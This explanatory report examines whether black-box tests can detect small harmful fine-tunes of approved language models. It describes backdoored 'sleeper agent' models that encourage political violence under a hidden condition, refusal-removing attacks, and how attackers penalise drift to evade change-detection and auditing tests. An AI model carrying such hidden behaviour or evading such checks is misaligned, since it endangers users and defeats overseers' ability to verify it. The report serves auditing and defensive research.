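# Can black-box testing catch a small harmful fine-tune of an approved model?

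## What is the problem, and what does each kind of tester see?

Black-box testing of a language model means sending it prompts and reading its responses. Companies, customers and regulators use such tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy, but their approval covers only one particular version. Anyone with access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, can later train it further, and a short training run can add a harmful behaviour while leaving nearly everything else unchanged. A tester's chance of catching this depends mostly on how often the harmful behaviour appears and on what the tester can see.

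Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, deliberately built models of this sort. They further trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available chat model, on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some, the user held extreme views that would help one particular politician if acted on, and the assistant encouraged the user to act, even when that meant political violence or terrorism. In the others, the politician was different or the condition was missing, and the assistant refused. The finished models encouraged harmful action in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of those with a different politician.

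On everyday chats, fine-tuning barely changed the models' outputs. Lamerton and Roger measured the KL divergence between the old and new models, which is how far one probability distribution lies from another, in units called nats. They found less than 0.006 nats per token, roughly the gap between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the time.

Suppose someone serves one of these models under the original's name through an API, the programming interface through which customers send prompts and get replies. The approved model is the version that passed its tests. The suspect model is the one now behind the API, which may or may not be the approved model. A careful tester may also have a reference model, a trusted copy of the approved model that still answers queries. This tester has never heard of the politician. The suspect model answers ordinary questions normally, and its answers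 don't point to the one kind of conversation that would reveal the change.

### Why the extra training is cheap

Pre-training a model on an enormous body of text takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a much smaller dataset. The trainer supplies example conversations and adjusts the weights to make the replies in them more probable. According to the same report, fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, reportedly cost about $10,000. A narrow fine-tune, which changes behaviour on a small set of inputs and barely affects the rest, can cost far less.

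Much of the saving comes from low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers called weight matrices. In GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a typical one measures 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million numbers, and full fine-tuning can alter every one of them. With LoRA the trainer leaves the original matrix $W$ alone and learns two thin matrices whose product gets added to it:

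$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 4 or 16. At rank 4, $B$ and $A$ for that GPT-3 matrix hold a total of 98,304 numbers, about 1,500 times fewer than $W$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the approved model. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, and the file they had to save shrank from 350GB to 35MB.

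After training, anyone can add $BA$ to $W$ and store the sum. The merged model has the same shape and runs at the same speed as the original, so a tester cannot detect the change from file size or response time.

An addition this small can still store a lot of information. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning in experiments on small and medium-sized datasets. Even a rank-1 addition to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million trainable numbers, and the lab estimated that a training run on 10,000 maths problems supplies only about 320,000 bits to store. Lamerton and Roger's politician example used a rank-16 addition. LoRA also shifted the weights about 250 times less than full fine-tuning when Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, trained a small Qwen model for 256 steps with each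 method.

### Three kinds of harmful fine-tune

The crudest kind of harmful fine-tune removes refusals, so an approved chat model that declined to explain how to build a weapon will explain it after the change. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an earlier attack that needs only ten training examples, which teach the model to adopt a new, obedient identity. The damage is broad, and a tester can look for it by asking harmful questions. In some versions, though, the damage appears only under the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) that the attacker used in training.

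A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In the simplest form, both the trigger string and the response are fixed. Researchers often call models with backdoors sleeper agents. They are easy to make. For comparison with their main models, Lamerton and Roger trained a fixed-trigger backdoor that fired close to 100% of the time after fewer than 1,000 examples. An attacker can also make the trigger depend on several conditions at once. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) imagine a coding agent that plants exploitable bugs only when the code looks American and contains a certain company's name. The developer's own tests would be unlikely to include that combination.

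Lamerton and Roger's main models are of a more flexible kind, triggered by a situation or topic rather than a single string, and their harmful replies differ from one conversation to the next. The attacker needs more training data for this kind and gets less reliable behaviour, hence the 70%. Keeping the behaviour narrow also takes care. When they trained a model on the harmful conversations alone, without the contrasting refusals, it misfired in 22% of the conversations that lacked the condition and in 19% of those about other politicians. A tester is more likely to come across the harmful behaviour by chance in a model like that.

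In each of these cases, the tester's chance of catching the change depends on the trigger rate ε, the share of test prompts that contain the trigger. If the fine-tune removed refusals, the tester can push ε close to 1 by sending harmful requests. If the trigger is a random passphrase, ε is practically zero for anyone who does not know the phrase. If the trigger is a topic, ε falls somewhere in between, depending on what the tester thinks to ask about.

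### Four settings

An API provider may quietly serve a different model from the one it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with Meta's published weights and found that 11 differed. The result shows no sign of malice, as providers compress models to save money or get a setting wrong. But customers would have had no more warning of a malicious change. The researchers could run their own reference model because Llama's weights are public. A customer of a closed model has, at best, saved replies from an earlier date to compare with new ones.

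In a fine-tuning service, the roles are reversed, and the customer may be the attacker. The customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains a model on it and decides whether to let the resulting model run. Egler and colleagues study this case, in which the tester is the provider and has almost everything, including the dataset and the model before and after fine-tuning.

People who download a model from a public repository can examine its weights at leisure, but they lack a reliable account of how those weights were produced. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. If the uploader names a public model as the starting point, the downloader can fetch that model and use it as a reference, provided the claim is true.

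Lastly, an insider may alter the model after approval. Insiders already have legitimate access to data and systems, so they don't need to break in as an outsider would, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) of a US research programme on hidden triggers. Chauvin and colleagues describe three similar incidents in 2025, in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees. Those changes affected the instructions but not the weights, and they were clumsy enough for the public to notice. In principle the company has everything it needs to investigate, but in practice that depends on whether the insider could also access the reference copy and the training logs.

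| Setting | Likely tester | Reference model | Training data | Suspect model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider silently serves an altered model | Customer or regulator | Tester, if the weights are public; otherwise provider only | Provider | Provider |
| Customer uses a fine-tuning service | Provider | Provider | Provider, from the customer's upload | Provider |
| Download from a public repository | Downloader | Downloader, if the base model is public | Uploader | Downloader |
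| Insider's change after approval | Company's own staff | Company, if a copy is out of the insider's reach | Insider, and company if it keeps good logs | Company |

An outside evaluator with an API key cannot tell the insider's work from any other silent update.

### What the tester can see

Access runs roughly from least to most as follows.

1. Text only. The tester writes prompts and reads replies. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is unreliable for finding backdoors, because nobody can cover the space of possible inputs and testers have to guess which ones matter.
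2. Text with log probabilities. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. Suppose a fine-tune raises the chance of some token from 1% to 2%. From text alone a tester would need a couple of thousand samples from each model to notice with any confidence, whereas log probabilities show it within a few calls. Chauvin and colleagues found them on 23% of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, usually for between 5 and 20 tokens at a time.
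3. Training data. The tester reads the examples on which somebody fine-tuned the model, and so may see the harm spelled out, or at least a hint of what to ask.
4. Weights and activations. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a prompt. A tester at this level has white-box access, and can compare the suspect weights with the approved ones directly or look for traces of a behaviour that no prompt has yet brought out.

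The usual labels for access are not used consistently. Casper and colleagues count log probabilities as "grey-box", while Chauvin and colleagues call their own log-probability test a black-box method. The second usage suits this question better, because a tester who gets log probabilities still has only an API. Also, not every level of access includes the ones before it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, and this is the access someone has after downloading a model.

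Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for testers. They suggest that the lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough when a developer releases a minor update to an existing model. This advice is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, which are their concern, but it looks wrong for tampering. A narrow fine-tune is a minor update by any measure of size, but its size is a poor guide to how harmful it is.

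### Counting hits and false alarms

Two numbers describe how good a test is. Detection power is the probability that it flags an altered model. The false positive rate is the probability that it flags a model that should have passed. Egler and colleagues report counts for both. Their auditor was an AI agent that could read the fine-tuning data and query the models before and after fine-tuning. It gave each fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers flagged every fine-tune that scored above a threshold.

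| | Flagged | Passed | Total audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tune | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Benign fine-tune | 1 | 99 | 100 |

The auditor's power was 90 out of 160, or 56%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Lowering the threshold raised power to 60% but also raised the false positive rate to 5%.

The 160 audits covered eight harmful fine-tunes, twenty audits each, and the 100 covered only five benign ones. Even if all 100 were independent, a single false alarm among them would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. The 56% is also an average over very different attacks, so it is a poor guide to the test's power against any one of them, which depends on the kind of alteration.

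Harmful fine-tunes are presumably rare, so even a low false positive rate can make most flags false. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and ten are malicious. A test with the power and false positive rate in the table would catch five or six of the ten and flag about 100 innocent customers, so roughly 19 flags in 20 would be false.

### Noticing a change and finding the harm

"Altered" can mean two things, and a test that is good at one may be useless at the other.

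In change detection, the tester checks whether the suspect model differs at all from the reference model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames this as whether $\theta_0 = \theta_1$, where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the weights at the first and second visits. A tester with only API access cannot see the weights, so Gao and colleagues ask whether $P = Q$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the reference and suspect models' distributions of replies to a chosen set of prompts. The two questions usually have the same answer, but a new system prompt or a different make of chip can change the replies without changing the weights.

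In harm detection, the tester tries to determine whether the suspect model has a harmful behaviour that the reference model lacks. This requires finding an input that brings out the behaviour, or some other evidence of it.

Change detection can be much easier, because fine-tuning tends to alter a model's behaviour outside the task it was tuned for. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia passages shifted enough for their test to detect. A tester might therefore notice a backdoor's side effects without ever sending the trigger. But the tester would learn almost nothing beyond the fact that something had changed. Chauvin and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish a new model from new infrastructure or identify the kind of change. A change detector is right to flag a model that the provider has only compressed to save money, but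 flagging that model as harmful would be a false alarm.

An attacker can also work to reduce the leak. If a backdoored model's replies matched the reference model's exactly on every prompt without the trigger, it would pass any change test that never sent the trigger, however many prompts the tester used. Lamerton and Roger trained their backdoored models with a penalty for drifting from the original on ordinary chats. Their three main models ended up between 0.002 and 0.005 nats away, a very small difference that a sensitive enough test could still find in principle.

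## Can a tester tell from outputs that the model has changed at all?

A language model picks each token partly at random, so two identical copies often give different replies to the same prompt. If the reference model and the suspect model answer one question differently, that tells the tester almost nothing about whether the suspect model has been changed. The tester needs many replies from each model and a way to decide whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

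A tester can use a two-sample test to compare outputs from the approved model with outputs from the model being tested. The tester reduces the difference between the two samples to one number, then calculates the p-value, which is how often two samples from the same model would differ by at least that much. A tester who raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 5% will raise a false alarm for about 5% of unaltered models, so the threshold sets the false positive rate.

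### Comparing two piles of text

Gao and colleagues, who named the problem model equality testing, started with 25 short snippets of Wikipedia in five languages and asked each model to continue them. With an average of ten continuations per snippet, they had 250 replies from each model, each up to 50 tokens long. To compare two continuations $y$ and $y'$ of the same snippet, they counted the positions at which both have the same token:

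$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

They then averaged this similarity over pairs of replies from the reference model $P$, over pairs from the suspect model $Q$, and over mixed pairs with one reply from each. The test number, called the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, combines the three averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y'_P)]+\mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y'_Q)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

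If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. For an example where they differ, suppose replies are one token long. The reference model answers "yes" 50% of the time and the suspect model 60%, and both otherwise answer "no". Two reference replies match with probability 0.50, two suspect replies with probability 0.52, and a mixed pair with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.50 + 0.52 − 1.00 = 0.02, which is also the sum of the squared changes in the two probabilities. Because of the squaring, a change in a common token adds far more to the MMD than a change in a rare one. A token that goes from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0001.

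Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew both samples from the reference model and recomputed the MMD to see how large it gets by chance. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test's median power was 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. It also detected a fine-tune of Llama-3 8B more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, or 42 training steps. That was full fine-tuning, though, and the attacker in the previous section would probably use LoRA.

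### Ranking each reply among the reference model's own

A tester who runs the reference model on local hardware can generate as many replies as needed, but has to pay for each reply from the API. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this situation in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. For each of 100 prompts from real users' conversations with ChatGPT, they bought one reply from the API and generated 100 from the reference model.

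Each reply gets a score for how unusual it is under the reference model. At each position, the reference model ranks every token in its vocabulary by probability, with the most probable token ranked 1. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the reply's tokens. A reply made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero, and more unusual replies score higher.

The tester then finds where the API's reply to prompt $i$ falls among the $m$ reference replies. If $b_i$ of them have a lower score and $e_i$ have exactly the same score, the reply's rank is

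$$r_i=\frac{b_i+U_i\,e_i}{m}$$

$U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API's reply scores higher than 63 of the 100 reference replies and ties with none, $r_i$ is 0.63. When the suspect model is the reference model, the API's reply is one more draw from the same source, so $r_i$ is about equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. If a fine-tune has made the replies less typical of the reference model, the values cluster towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the 100 values are from an even spread.

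Zhu and colleagues also wanted to catch a provider who serves the altered model only some of the time. They described such a provider as a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{tgt}}(y\mid x)=(1-q(x))\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+q(x)\,\pi_{\text{alt}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{tgt}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the API gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{alt}}$ are the corresponding probabilities for the reference and altered models, and $q(x)$ is the share of requests with prompt $x$ that go to the altered model. A backdoor with no side effects on ordinary replies fits the same equation, with $q(x)$ equal to 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise.

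In the experiments, the researchers used the same $q$ for every prompt. They varied it from 0 to 1, measured power at each value and took the area under the power curve. A perfect test would score about 1, and a test that did no better than its false positive rate would score 0.05. They began with quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. The table gives the areas for their test and for model equality testing.

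| Altered model | Rank-based test | Model equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

Neither test could distinguish 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma from the originals. Those versions differ slightly on all prompts, so the failure suggests the tests would also struggle to catch a change that is slight on ordinary prompts and large only on a few. A hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules was much easier to catch, with areas of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank-based test.

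Zhu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B for five passes over 500 examples, which were either ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset or harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails. The rank-based test outperformed model equality testing in every case and detected changes within the first pass, about 16 training steps. It detected the benign fine-tunes as well as the harmful ones.

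### Reading the probabilities directly

When an API returns log probabilities, as some do, the tester doesn't have to estimate the model's probabilities from samples of text. Chauvin and colleagues sent the one-letter prompt "x" and asked for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates for that token.

In principle one request to each model should settle the matter, since the same weights should give the same numbers. In practice the numbers wobble. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic. Successive requests may also land on different chips. So the researchers repeated the request $N$ times at each visit and averaged the log probability of each token. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ at the first and second visits,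 the test number is the mean gap over all the tokens seen:

$$S=\frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

An API that returns only the top 20 tokens may leave a token out of some replies. When that happened, the researchers filled in the lowest value on that reply's list, since the missing token's value cannot be higher.

The p-value comes from a permutation test. The tester pools all $2N$ replies, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups of $N$ and computes $S$ again. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave an $S$ at least as large as the real one. If the model has not changed, it makes no difference which visit a reply came from, and the real $S$ will look like the shuffled ones.

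Chauvin and colleagues also built a benchmark, TinyChange, to find out how small a change each method can detect. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They altered the models by full or LoRA fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step, by deleting some weights, or by adding random noise. They compared their method with model equality testing and with a simpler approach that gives the original and altered models 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares their scores.

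The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen test of an altered model gives a higher number than a randomly chosen test of an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The costs assume hourly sampling for a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
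| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in their accuracy could be due to chance, but their costs differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Log-probability tracking could also detect full fine-tuning after a single step.

All three methods had trouble with LoRA, which Chauvin and colleagues attributed to how little it moves the weights. The gap was widest in the shortest runs, at about 3,000 times after one step. These results may not carry over to real attacks, because the LoRA runs in TinyChange were very light, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of one in a million and at most 512 examples. Lamerton and Roger used a rate 100 times higher and roughly 10,000 steps of eight conversations each. Zhu and colleagues used the same higher rate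 and could detect their LoRA fine-tunes within about 16 steps. An attacker who wants complicated behaviour has to train hard enough to get it, and will probably move the weights much further than TinyChange did.

It is less clear how much that movement would affect the first token after an "x". A fine-tune that penalizes drift on ordinary chats may barely change that token.

### How much text would an ideal tester need?

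Lamerton and Roger's 7-billion-parameter model, which had a hidden loyalty to one politician, differed from its base by 0.0043 nats per token on ordinary chats. The following estimate of how much text a tester would need to notice this difference is original to this report. It assumes the tester has every advantage, so it is roughly a minimum.

Suppose the tester knows exactly what probability both models give to every token. The best possible test then takes each token of the suspect model's output, divides its probability under the reference model $P$ by its probability under the fine-tuned model $Q$, and adds up the logarithms over $n$ tokens:

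$$\Lambda=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{Q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Write $K$ for the KL divergence per token. If the text comes from the reference model, each token adds $K$ to the total on average. If it comes from the fine-tuned model, each token subtracts about $K$. For two models this close together, the variance per token is about $2K$ in both cases. After $n$ tokens the total is therefore centred on either $+nK$ or $-nK$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2nK}$, and the tester goes by its sign. For an error rate of 5% in each direction, the centre has to be 1.645 standard deviations from zero:

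$$nK=1.645\sqrt{2nK}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{2(1.645)^2}{K}\approx\frac{5.4}{K}$$

With $K=0.0043$, this is about 1,260 tokens, or a few long chat replies. For the smallest of Lamerton and Roger's models, at 0.0019 nats, it is about 2,850 tokens.

The calculation assumes that the tester knows both distributions, that the total is close to normally distributed, and that the API adds no noise. It also assumes that the tester's chats show the same average drift as those Lamerton and Roger measured. The normal approximation is reasonable over a thousand tokens if no single token dominates the sum, but the other assumptions are more of a problem.

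A real tester does not know $Q$, so they cannot concentrate on the tokens whose probabilities changed, as the ideal test can. They have to look for a change in any direction across the whole vocabulary, which for Llama-3 is 128,256 tokens. Most of what they pick up will be noise from tokens whose probabilities barely moved. Serving noise makes this harder, because even a deployment of the approved model differs a little from the tester's copy. The tester then has to tell a small harmful drift from a small harmless one, and more samples do not help if the two are the same size.

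Regular monitoring takes even more tokens per test, because each test needs a lower false positive rate. An hourly test with a false positive rate of 5% would raise about 440 false alarms a year. To reduce that to about one, the tester needs a rate of 1 in 10,000, and even the ideal test would then use about 3,350 tokens each time.

The published tests do collect that much text. The rank-based test draws up to 3,000 tokens from the API and model equality testing up to 12,500. This doesn't show that either would catch the hidden loyalty, because both use the text much less efficiently than the ideal test, and neither paper describes a fine-tune with a penalty for drift. Lamerton and Roger measured the 0.0043 on the same kind of chats they used for the penalty, so the model may have drifted further on other kinds of prompts, which could help the tester.

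### Getting more out of text alone

The calculation applies to ordinary chat, and a tester can choose more revealing prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a way to find them without seeing any probabilities. It depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Suppose two tokens are far ahead of all the others, and let $\delta$ be the gap between the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives them. At temperature $T$, the model picks the first with probability

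$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

If the two most likely tokens are exactly tied, the model picks each half the time at any temperature above zero. If a fine-tune then raises the first token's logit 0.01 above the second's, the first token's probability at temperature 1 goes from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At temperature 0.001, it goes from 50% to 99.995%, and a few samples are enough. If the tokens' logits were far apart to begin with, low temperature makes the change harder to detect, because the model gives the same answer before and after it.

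The paper calls prompts with such ties "border inputs". Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding creates them, and batch effects can make a near-tie resolve differently from one request to the next. To find border inputs, the researchers sent single-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that gave more than one answer. They found at least one on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints.

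The method, B3IT, then samples five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with 50 stored samples for each input. One input would not be enough, because when the model is evenly split between two answers, three samples will all match a quarter of the time. On an expanded version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next best method that uses only text, model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67 a year. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

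This is a big improvement, and it weakens the case that a tester needs log probabilities. But border inputs are so sensitive that even harmless changes to the model will alter its outputs on them. They are also specific to one model, so the tester may have to search for new ones after a genuine update.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids the search by using the same prompts for every model. The system makes 800 short requests, turns each reply into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between the new vectors and the stored ones. It accumulates evidence across rounds, so a change too small to detect at once can still trigger an alarm later. In controlled trials, new model versions, quantization and different serving software all triggered an alarm at the next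 round. A cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 rounds to detect. The trials didn't include a fine-tune.

An earlier method compared models' writing style. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and compared features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. The method could tell one OpenAI model from another, but those models differ far more than an approved model and a narrow fine-tune of it.

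### Alarms from harmless changes

A tester can't tell from an alarm alone what caused it, and some causes are trivial. When Zhu and colleagues ran model equality testing on a copy of Mistral served by Hugging Face, the test raised an alarm every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. Restoring the space cut the alarm rate to 21%. Running the same model on a different type of graphics chip also raised alarm rates a little. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, model equality testing flagged the unchanged models in 8% to 14% of trials, and the rank-based test flagged them in 6% to 9%.

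Chauvin and colleagues sent their "x" prompt every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They deliberately set a high threshold, counting a change only when the test number jumped at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. In 34 of the 37 cases the model had public weights, so customers might have expected it to stay the same. The researchers asked some of the providers what had happened. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

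B3IT found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. Only one directly matched a public announcement. Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer one. Parasail, another provider, privately told Leshin and colleagues that one of their alarms was due to a switch to other hardware after a machine failed. In their tests of the model Kimi K2, the provider DeepInfra set off their system in nearly every round, while the copy served by the model's developer never set it off.

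Most of these changes were probably innocent, but nobody outside the companies can check. If an average endpoint shifts about once a year for ordinary business reasons, one more shift is only weak evidence of tampering. Chauvin and colleagues suggest treating an alarm as a prompt for a more expensive investigation, which seems right. A regulator could go further and suspend the model's approval until the provider explains the change. That only works if providers are required to explain changes, and at present they aren't.

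*AgentProv* (2026) tries to ignore harmless changes by testing which tool a model chooses to call, such as a search engine or a calculator, rather than how it words its replies. In its experiments, this method was less sensitive to harmless deployment changes than tests on text were. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports how often text tests reject an otherwise honest model when the provider adds a system prompt. Model equality testing rejected such models 67% of the time and the rank-based test 53%. These alarms were correct in that the replies had changed, but the weights had not. A test that looks only at tool choices would miss a fine-tune that does harm without affecting them, and an attacker could similarly exploit any other kind of change that a test ignores.

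### Why fingerprinting answers a different question

Testers can also use related methods to try to identify the model behind an API. These methods can be very accurate, but that doesn't necessarily make them a good check for tampering.

Parikh's method asks everyday questions with one-word answers, such as "Name a smell" or "Name a poet". Models mostly give the same answers, but each has some unusual ones that it tends to repeat, such as "petrichor" where others answer "lavender". Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer. The method identifies an unknown model by picking the one most likely to have produced its answers. Forty answers were enough to identify the exact model 92.5% of the time. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, ask for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 in a single reply, and from that alone they identify the right model out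 of 51 about 93% of the time.

Both methods choose from a fixed list, so they identify an unlisted model as its nearest relative on that list. For a narrow fine-tune of an approved model, that will almost always be the approved model, so the tester would not learn that the model had changed even if the method worked as designed.

Parikh's audit of 96 endpoints shows that an endpoint can be identified as the right model and still answer differently from other copies of that model. The audit identified 92 endpoints as the model they were sold as. One of the other four was sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but served Google's Gemma 4. Parikh also compared each endpoint's answers with those from other providers of the same model, which is a form of change detection. This flagged 22 endpoints as different, 18 of which were still identified as the right model. Some of the 18 differed because the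 provider had changed the setting that controls whether the model reasons before it answers. An endpoint with a small malicious fine-tune could easily have been among the 18.

Provenance tests go further in the same direction, because they check whether one model descends from another. Companies want to catch rivals who fine-tune their models in breach of a licence, so the tests have to keep working after further training. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, check whether a suspect model's outputs resemble the supposed parent's more closely than those of unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, they found 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of the models they flagged were descendants. *Stemma* (2026) counts two models as related if they are identical or if one derives from the other. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large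 Language Models* (2026) looks for every ancestor of a model that has several.

An approved model and its backdoored fine-tune are related by any of these definitions, so a good provenance test should report them as related. Such a test is still useful to someone who downloads a model from a public repository and has only the uploader's claim about which model it was built on. If the test supports that claim, the downloader knows which public model to use as the reference.

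## How many queries does it take to hit a rare trigger?

A change test can show that the suspect model differs from the reference model. To find the harm itself, a tester usually has to send a prompt that contains the trigger. Suppose the tester draws prompts at random from a large pool, such as past customer conversations, and a share ε of them contain the trigger. Each prompt misses it with probability 1 − ε, so the chance that $m$ independent prompts all miss it is

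$$P(\text{miss})=(1-\varepsilon)^m\approx e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives

$$m\ge\frac{\ln 20}{\varepsilon}\approx\frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

If one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of hitting it, or about 3 million if one in a million does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries. With 1,000 prompts, a tester has a 63% chance of hitting the more common trigger and a 0.1% chance of hitting the rarer one.

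The trigger may also fail to produce the harmful behaviour, as happened about 30% of the time with Lamerton and Roger's models. If it produces the behaviour with probability $r$, the chance of a harmful reply per prompt falls from ε to ε$r$, and the number of prompts needed rises by a factor of 1/$r$.

| Trigger rate | 95% chance, always fires | 95% chance, fires 70% of the time | 99% chance, fires 70% of the time |
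|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 430 | 660 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,300 | 6,600 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.3 million | 6.6 million |

A tester with a fixed budget does best to send each prompt only once. Sending each one twice raises the chance that a triggered prompt produces harm from 70% to 91%, but halves the number of different prompts. The table also assumes that the tester recognises every harmful reply, and all its numbers double if an automated grader overlooks half of them.

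### What a clean test rules out

The same formula also gives an upper limit on the rate of harmful replies when a test finds none. If a tester sends 10,000 prompts and sees no harmful replies, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after $m$ trials without a harmful reply, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/$m$.

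That limit is not very reassuring for a large service. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 750,000 harmful replies a day, and even one in a million would mean 2,500.

In a very long test, some harmful replies will have nothing to do with a trigger. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to ordinary chat models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but 74% of them harmfully at least once when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each.

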